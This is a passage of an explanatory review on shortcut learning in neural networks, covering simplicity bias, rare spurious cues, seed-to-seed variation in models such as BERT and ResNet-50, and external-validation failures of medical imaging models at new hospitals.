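The amount of data may also matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that describes a rule and then the labels given that rule. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer errors to correct. Correcting a rule that is right 80% of the time takes at least 0.72 bits per example, compared with 0.47 for one that is right 90% of the time. If the easy cue were right 80% of the time and the harder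 cue 90%, the harder cue would save about 65 bits of corrections over the 256 training examples that Hermann and Lampinen used. If its rule took 100 more bits to describe, the easy cue would still give the shorter message. With 2,560 examples, the harder cue would save about 650 bits and give the shorter message.

On this account, more data can rule out a trivial shortcut, but it can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark moved through the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors. If two cues are equally predictive, the complex one gives no extra compression, so networks should learn the simple one regardless of the amount of data. It is less clear how the account fits Shah and colleagues' 95% cue, since those networks had enough data to learn the perfect cues.

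### A handful of marked examples

In the experiments so far, the cue was present in most or all of the training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples are enough for a network to learn the cue. In each of three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 small images, they chose one class and added a fixed pattern to a few of its training images, such as a small square in a corner or faint noise over the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the chosen class rose by more than a tenth.

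With the strongest noise pattern, three marked images were enough to raise this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class, and sometimes one was enough. Patterns spread over the whole picture generally had a stronger effect than small ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but it fell significantly when every test image carried the pattern. Yang and colleagues mention a face-recognition case in which one training photograph showed Tony Blair against a pink background, and the model then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

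A network can learn a cue from three marked images yet fail to learn to disregard one from 56 images of waterbirds on land. These results are compatible because they use different measures. A rise of a tenth in one probability shows that the cue has some influence, but a cue can have that much influence without deciding the answer. Rare cues are still a problem for someone auditing the data, because a pattern in three of 60,000 images contributes almost nothing to any overall correlation. Every image with the pattern has the same label, but with only three cases, that could easily be a coincidence.

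### Larger networks

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks had higher worst-group error on CelebA when training gave extra weight to rare groups. They found the same on Waterbirds, where the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model that could not fit all its training examples and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every one.

A simulation helped to explain this. Each of 3,000 examples contained 100 very noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or made it agree with the label only half the time. The harm therefore came from combining a large model, a clear cue and few examples in which the cue and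 label disagreed.

A large model can fit any example by memorising it, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours rules that leave fewer examples to memorise. In the simulation, the best rule based on the core measurements alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise. A rule based on the cue would leave only the 300 exceptions. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it does better by using the core measurements when the exceptions carry extra weight.

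Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models can't be assumed safe. Developers can apply that weight only if they already know which groups matter.

### Core features that a network encodes but barely uses

The last layer of a typical image network computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have extracted. If the network fails on waterbirds on land, either the earlier layers have lost the information about the bird, or the last layer gives it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points to the last layer. Retraining that layer alone, on data where the background no longer predicts the label, can help only if the earlier layers already encode the bird. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov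 and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that networks often encode core features despite the cue.

The Waterbirds models in the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues support this view. The small and large models all used the output of the same fixed network, which was pretrained on other photographs. The small model's better result shows that this output contained usable information about the birds, so a lack of such information cannot explain why the large models failed.

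Hermann and Lampinen found something different in networks that they trained from scratch. They trained a separate classifier, called a decoder, to recover each cue from a network's internal activity. The decoder recovered the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful decoders did little better. In their image experiments, training sometimes made a perfectly predictive feature harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network. Prior training may account for the difference, since a network that has already learned to recognise many objects can represent birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. A core feature can still be present inside a network without having much effect on its answers.

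### Newer architectures

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and many used convolutional image networks or small feed-forward ones. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, seem to favor simple rules at least as strongly. *Sometimes less is more*, a paper from October 2026, compares transformers with plain feed-forward networks on tasks with several cues whose predictivity and availability the experimenters set. Each cue is a parity, which depends on whether certain inputs contain an odd or even number of ones. The paper reports that transformers had a stronger simplicity bias, which made them less prone to overfitting and better at learning from noisy data.

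The same tendency can do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines transformers trained on inputs with random errors and then used on clean inputs. They do well on some rules, including parity, for which the best predictor is the same with and without the errors. On other rules, they can fail to predict accurately on clean inputs. Both papers use small artificial tasks, so they are evidence about the architecture and not about the large pretrained models that companies build with it.

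### From planted cues to unnamed ones

Planted-cue experiments can show that a cue caused a failure because the experimenter knows the cue and can change it alone. This is rarely possible with natural data. Sagawa and colleagues note that real groups can differ in more than the cue, for example in how many of their labels are wrong. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on partly synthetic datasets because features have no general, rigorous definition and are easier to define in such data.

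Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Together, the three cues did not account for the networks' 100% accuracy on pictures where all the cues agreed, so the researchers concluded that the networks were also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

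Rankings of cues do not carry over reliably from one dataset to another either. In Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures, networks relied on shape more than texture, but Hermann and colleagues (2023) cite several studies in which networks trained on ordinary photographs relied more on texture. Availability depends on how a cue appears in a particular set of images. With natural images, researchers have mostly inferred it from what the trained network did, which helps explain the network's behavior but does not predict it. In Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird.

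Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks came to rely on the features that a decoder could recover most easily before training, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. They suggest using this measurement to predict, with little computation, which features a model might use. In the two-hospital example, a developer could train one decoder for the marker and another for pneumonia on an untrained network and compare their accuracy. But the marker decoder needs films labelled by marker, so the developer would already have to suspect the marker.

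## Training the same model again with a different random seed

Some experiments test whether the same training procedure produces the same rule each time. Researchers train models with the same data, architecture and code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then select the models with about equal held-out scores and compare them on stress tests, each of which checks one required behaviour. If the models differ on these tests, nobody could have predicted the difference from the data or the architecture, because all the models shared both.

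### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers adapt to a task by fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier. The task is to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

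On held-out pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. The researchers then ran the copies on HANS, a stress test for shortcuts that models tend to learn from MultiNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. It fails on this pair, because the first sentence does not imply the second:

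- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

Accuracy on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%.

All the copies did badly on one kind of sentence pair. When the first sentence was in the passive voice ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second reversed the roles ("The student stopped the doctor"), no copy got more than 4% right. Retraining would not have exposed this shared fault, so agreement between copies is not evidence that they are right.

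The copies that handled word order better seem to have reached a different kind of solution from the rest. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Small differences early in fine-tuning could determine which basin a copy ends up in.

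### Photographs and medical images

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same design to several kinds of model. For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images. One stress test used artificially corrupted versions of the held-out photographs. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

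| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in average accuracy is much larger than the spread between copies, so most of the loss here is common to all of them. But for ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is still more than ten times the spread on ordinary ones. A copy's held-out score also did little to predict its score on corrupted images. It predicted the ObjectNet score somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

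The researchers also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more in AUC on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, the predicted probabilities matched the true disease rates about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but one copy's matched better than the other's on the fifth.

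The evidence from skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a diagnostic network varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, and sampling noise could explain the variation in three of them. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.03, but with four independent checks, at least one result that low would occur by chance about one time in nine. The researchers called these results exploratory.

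### Gendered associations and hospital routines

Pretraining has a random seed too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To check for a gender shortcut, they measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

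This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, though all performed similarly on the main task. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, held-out accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among *different types* of model. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so part of the difference existed before fine-tuning.

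The last case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the health records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in a routine morning panel, and take extra samples later in the day from patients who need closer watching. The condition is about equally common at all hours, but among six-hour periods with a creatinine sample, it is present in 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after. The time of a blood test is therefore a cue that depends on hospital routine.

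D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Among the five versions with one design, the gap between the best and worst scores in each six-hour period grew from 0.2–0.3 points to 0.4–0.5 points. That increase is small, but individual predictions differed more than the average scores did. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times, and one was far more sensitive to these changes than the other. A model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the held-out test, so no version needed that cue to reach its score.

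### One stress test does not stand in for another

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models on MultiNLI with different seeds and found that a model's score on one stress test was usually a poor guide to its score on tests of other behaviours. A developer therefore could not choose a copy with one test and expect it to do well on the rest. Besides HANS, they used 11 tests that, for example, introduced spelling mistakes or added empty phrases such as "and true is true". The rank correlation between a model's HANS score and its score on each of the other tests lay between −0.1 and 0.2. Strong correlations appeared mainly between tests of the same behaviour.

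The held-out score did not predict stress-test results much better. Its rank correlation with the HANS score was 0.07, and its highest with any stress test was 0.43, for spelling mistakes. A developer who needs several behaviours therefore has to test each one on the copy that will be deployed, because published results for another copy of the same architecture may not apply.

### Real differences and noise

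Some of the spread between copies is noise from testing on a limited number of examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when he split the test set in half, the top quarter of copies on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the copies' true accuracies, on unlimited data from the same source, had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

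For tasks with two labels, Jordan derived a simple formula for the noise. If the error rate is e, the test has n examples and the copies are truly equally good, the variance of their test scores is approximately

e / (2n).

The formula assumes that the copies' votes are calibrated, meaning that if 30% of copies give a set of images a particular label, 30% of those images really have it. With a 20% error rate and 200 test cases, the standard deviation of the error rate between copies is 2.2 percentage points. Retraining a model many times and keeping the copy with the best held-out score would mostly select for luck.

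Under a distribution shift, the differences between copies were real. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of another network on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. With the larger spread, a typical set of 50 copies would contain two that differ by more than a point. He did not know why the variation appears with the shift. His results support the main claim of the seed experiments, but they also show that researchers need to check how much of the spread on a small stress test is noise.

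Copies with equal true accuracy can still disagree on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the 60,000 copies classified one test image correctly, so its label depended largely on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of held-out photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. In the two-hospital example, the marker rule and the lung rule both score 80% on the pooled films but disagree on 32% of them, so those patients' diagnoses would depend on which rule the model happened to learn.

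### Comparing one medical model with another

Seed variation also affects claims that a new model is better than an old one. Such claims usually allow for the limited number of test cases but not for the chance that retraining would change the result. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this second source of error to an existing method for medical imaging. For segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, the uncertainty in the difference between models A and B becomes

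SE² = SE²(test cases) + δA² + δB²,

where SE is the standard error and each δ is the standard deviation across seeds. A larger test set reduces the first term but not the other two. If both δs are one point, the standard error can never fall below 1.4 points. A lead of less than about 2.3 points would then leave more than a 5% chance that the other model is really better, however many patients are in the test.

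In their simulations with a δ of one point, Sanchez and colleagues found that a claim based on a one-point lead was very likely to be false at any test size. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, the risk of a false claim was above 5% even with a six-point lead. Under the method they extended, which did not count seed variation, the risk was already above 5% in 86% of published classification papers.

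These thresholds may be too strict for large tests. The estimates of δ came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's formula implies that noise alone can produce a spread of one or two points in tests that small. This comparison is rough because the estimates of δ were for scores other than accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues expect overall variability to be lower on larger test sets, but say it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

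### Why the measured spread is a lower bound

The seed is only one of many choices that developers make with little reason to prefer one option. D'Amour and colleagues list others, including the optimisation algorithm, the learning rate and the way the data are represented. Changing any of these could also produce different models with the same held-out score, so the researchers argue that varying the seed alone underestimates how unpredictable a model's behaviour is. Stress tests also measure only the behaviour that their designers thought to check.

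"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" also analyses a very wide network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. Two such networks with different random weights have the same held-out error, but a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple the error of either one while having little effect on the other. Every such network is vulnerable to some shift of this kind, and its random weights determine which one. The shift is chosen adversarially, however, so the result does not show how often ordinary changes in the data would do similar damage.

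### Averaging and larger pretraining

One response is to train several copies and average their predictions, which makes results more stable. In the figures that Sanchez and colleagues collected for one lymph-node task, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.4 points for single models and 0.5 points for averaged groups. But averaging favours whatever rule most copies have learned. On pixelated photographs, D'Amour and colleagues found that the average of all 50 ResNet-50 copies never beat the best single copy. Combining the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues would have a similar problem. Those copies got 19% of the subject-object swaps right on average. A majority vote is right only where at least half the copies are, so it could score at most about 38%, compared with 66% for the best single copy.

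It is less clear whether more pretraining helps. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50, and its copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 51% for copies of ResNet-50. But BiT had a larger standard deviation than ResNet-50 on three of the five stress tests in the table. All the BiT copies also started from the same pretrained network, so their results leave out any variation from pretraining. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning was unstable.

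*PolyPythias* (2025) gives the strongest support for the view that pretraining is stable. It pretrained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and concluded that they were largely stable, with some exceptions. However, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) found clear differences between seeds after fine-tuning two of these sizes. The training text stated which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. The models were then tested on naming the country a person lived in, using people for whom they had never had to combine the two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten seeds at 160 million parameters (adjustable weights), and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger models did better on average but varied more between seeds.

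Researchers have rarely run such comparisons on large models because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports large differences between five seeds on several language tasks, with none reliably best. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation from retraining was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. These results suggest that the choice of seed affects ordinary test scores, but don't measure how much models rely on shortcuts.

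For a larger sample, Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, fine-tuned them to compute angles between cities within the same region, and tested them on cities from different regions. Final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and just two of those were among the 10% of models with the lowest pretraining loss. Ranking the models by a simple readout of their internal activity before fine-tuning placed seven of the 15 in the top 10%. Yang and Park do not know whether the same pattern holds for much larger models.

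## Failures found when models were tested at new sites

External validation tests a finished model on data from a site or source that supplied none of its training data. If the score is lower there, the held-out test overestimated how well the model would perform on the new data. The lower score alone doesn't show why, because a new hospital can have different patients, scanners and record-keeping all at once. Field studies differ mainly in how well they separate the effect of a spurious cue from the effects of these other changes.

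### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The two-hospital example closely resembles a real study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained versions of a deep learning model on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for external validation. The table gives the AUC of each version.

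| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana, but it scored no higher than 0.805 within either training hospital. The pooled test also rewards a model for telling the hospitals apart, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the films with pneumonia and only 20% of the films without it. Zech and colleagues measured how much this was worth by ranking films by hospital alone, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. (They added this check only after an external review of their analysis.)

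The version trained on pooled data had the highest Indiana score of the three, so its fall there does not mean that pooling made the network worse. However, only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, and the score's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled test score was a bad forecast of performance in Indiana, and the separate scores for the two training hospitals would have been closer. Pooling the test data also raised the score of the version trained at Mount Sinai alone, which could not have learned differences between the hospitals from its training data. That version scored higher on the pooled test than at either hospital, so it must have ranked most of Mount Sinai's pneumonia films above NIH's healthy ones.

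To test whether networks learn to use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers drew five new sets of patients, each with 10,000 from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
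| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had equal rates, the hospital carried no information about the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved further apart, the internal score rose and the score in Indiana fell. The rise is statistically clear, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for the most extreme split (0.552 to 0.730) and the even split (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Because the films came from the same two hospitals each time, this experiment is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

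A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The regions are not independent, because the deep layers of a network combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. The researchers suggest that differences in scanning procedure or image compression could reveal the hospital.

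Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove such cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test scans. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the scans by hand.

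### Ink marks, arrows and text

Experimenters can test the effect of surgical ink directly by adding it to a patient's skin, whereas they can't change which hospital an X-ray came from. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested a commercial network for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, on pictures of 130 lesions with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin.

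The network correctly classified 84% of the 107 benign moles as benign when there was no ink in the image, but only 46% when there was ink beside the same moles. False alarms rose from 17 to 58. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC could have missed the increase in false alarms.

Since the lesions were the same in both sets of pictures, the ink is the obvious cause. The test included only 23 melanomas and does not show how often clinics photograph marked lesions. Later researchers have not always removed pictures of marked lesions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept them on the grounds that ink mattered less in a dataset without benign lesions, but acknowledged that doctors might outline the more suspicious melanomas.

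The COVID-19 pandemic produced many models with a similar weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited networks that detect the disease on chest X-rays. Developers had mostly published instructions rather than finished models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore built a representative network and trained hundreds of variants. The AUC fell from above 0.99 on held-out films to below 0.8 on films from other hospitals.

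Positive and negative films in the training data came largely from different collections, so any feature that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. This is the extreme version of the two-hospital example, where one hospital sends only ill patients and the other only healthy ones.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues in three ways. First, they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the film. Next, they used another kind of network to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The altered films usually fooled the original models, so those models must have been using some of the altered features. Finally, they swapped the text between a positive film and a negative one and found that the models' performance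 depended on the text. The swap is the most convincing check because it changes one cue and leaves the lungs unchanged.

In this audit, the results changed a lot with the data but little with the choice of architecture. The researchers recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative films.

A network can also focus on an irrelevant cue without performing any better for it. Physics World reported on networks that detect abnormalities in bone X-rays. Heatmaps showed the networks focusing on the printed labels in 89% of 500 cases. Labels alone gave an AUC of 0.638, so they carried some information about the diagnosis. But networks trained on X-rays with the labels covered scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.844 of networks trained on the originals.

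### Knees, beer and refried beans

A network can score above chance on a held-out test even when the images should contain no core feature. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where chance is 0.5.

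The cues included the model of X-ray machine and its location. If both diets and X-ray machines differ between regions, a network can predict diet by recognising the machine. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) described a potential shortcut in a more serious task, predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays. If outcomes differ between clinics, a network could seem to predict them by recognising a clinic's equipment.

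Removing the cues proved difficult. ZME Science reports that the networks still found irrelevant patterns after the pictures had been extensively processed to make them more uniform. Hill told Popular Science that if a network was prevented from learning one cue, it would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

This study had no external test, so it does not measure how far the scores would fall at other sites. Some of the signal might persist there, because knees can reveal something about a person's age and sex, which are related to drinking habits in many places. The task is so absurd that it is easy to see the network is not detecting beer in the knee, but a network that predicted future knee pain from the same cues would look much more credible.

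### Correlated markers in cancer tissue

Pathologists examine stained slices of tumours under a microscope, while laboratories run separate tests for mutations and other molecular markers that guide treatment. Several research groups have trained neural networks to predict these markers from images of the slices. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood et al., 2026) examined this approach on more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

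One difficulty is that markers often occur together. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene frequently accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* explains that a network could therefore predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI.

A hypothetical example shows how well a network can predict BRAF mutations by detecting only MSI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 100 of those 200 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 800. The network would flag 100 of the 140 tumours with a BRAF mutation and correctly leave 760 of the 860 others unflagged, for an AUC of 0.80. But it would flag all 200 tumours with MSI, so its AUC among them would be 0.5.

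Dawood and colleagues ran the corresponding test on real models. They scored the models within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with microsatellite instability, and found that accuracy fell substantially. They also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. For certain tasks, grade alone was about 75% accurate and the models just over 80%, so most of the models' accuracy could be achieved without a neural network.

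The network's performance falls within subgroups and is only slightly better than predicting from grade alone, which together make a shortcut likely. The fall alone isn't conclusive, because high-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart, and a network using the right features would then do worse on them too. The test doesn't require data from a new hospital, only a record of the related markers for each patient.

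External validation might have missed this problem, since the link between BRAF and MSI is biological and could hold in many hospitals. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital that uses this treatment, but it would miss collapsed lungs in patients who arrive in an emergency department and don't have a tube yet.

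### Wildlife cameras

The problem also occurs outside medicine. A camera trap photographs passing animals from a fixed position, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify animals in pictures from several locations in the American Southwest. The network was wrong about 19% of the time on new pictures from the same locations and about 41% of the time on pictures from new locations.

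Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates, but they were still about 20% at new locations and 8% at familiar ones. This suggests that the background was not the only cause of the gap, although the crops still included some background. A new camera also changes the lighting, distance and angle, and some species may be more common at the new location. The experiment shows a large failure to generalise but does not establish how much of it came from any one cue.

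### When a score falls for other reasons

A fall in performance at a new site does not by itself show that a model relied on a shortcut, as a well-known failure in American hospitals illustrates. Epic, a medical-records software company, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a threshold that produced alerts for 18% of stays, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

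Nobody showed that a shortcut caused this result. The developer and the hospital may have defined sepsis differently or counted warnings over different periods, and Michigan's patients may have differed from those in the training data. Wong and colleagues established that the forecast was wrong for their hospital, which is what a doctor there most needs to know, but that finding is not enough to predict where else the model would fail.

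The pneumonia study contains examples of several other causes, the simplest of which is a change in prevalence. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the network caught about 95% of the pneumonia films. When the network trained at Mount Sinai was tested there, 48% of the films it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.1% in Indiana. Most of this fall occurred because far fewer patients in Indiana were ill. Even if the network had cleared healthy patients equally well at both sites, the figure for Indiana would have been only about 1.7%. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect the AUC, which is one reason researchers use the AUC to compare sites.

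The sites also labelled films differently. At Mount Sinai, a film counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while in Indiana curators labelled films by hand from the reports. A network could give the same answer for two identical films and be right at one site and wrong at the other. Label differences can also raise a model's score at a new site, because a model trained on messy labels may do better on an outside collection from which a doctor has picked only clear cases.

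The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. If outpatients have milder pneumonia, it will be harder to detect even with a rule that uses only the lungs. Equipment can have a similar effect. A scanner that reverses light and dark might cause errors even in a network that had learned exactly what its designers intended.

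These other causes matter most for the versions trained at a single hospital. The NIH version's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when it was tested at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai version's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 when it was tested at NIH. Neither version could have learned to use the difference between the hospitals, because each was trained on data from only one. They may have relied on differences between scanners or departments within that hospital, but the study does not establish this.

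As in the planted-cue experiments, researchers can trace a drop in performance to a shortcut by changing only the cue, as they did with the ink and the swapped text. If they can't edit the cue, they can vary how strongly it correlates with the label in the training data, as they did with the five sets of pneumonia films. Comparing performance at two sites does neither, so it can't by itself show that a shortcut caused the drop.

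### How often scores fall, and by how much

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a systematic review, gives a rough idea of the size of the problem in radiology. It collected 86 algorithms that had both internal and external results, and 81% of them performed worse on the external data. If new sites made no difference, chance would produce a drop only about half the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance dropped by at least 0.05 for 49% of all 86 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

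These percentages don't measure how often models rely on shortcuts, because the review counted drops in performance from every cause. They may also misstate how often performance drops, because the review could include an algorithm only if someone had tested it on outside data and published the result, and developers have little reason to publish a bad one. Audits such as the one of COVID-19 models have the opposite bias, since researchers look hardest at models they already suspect.

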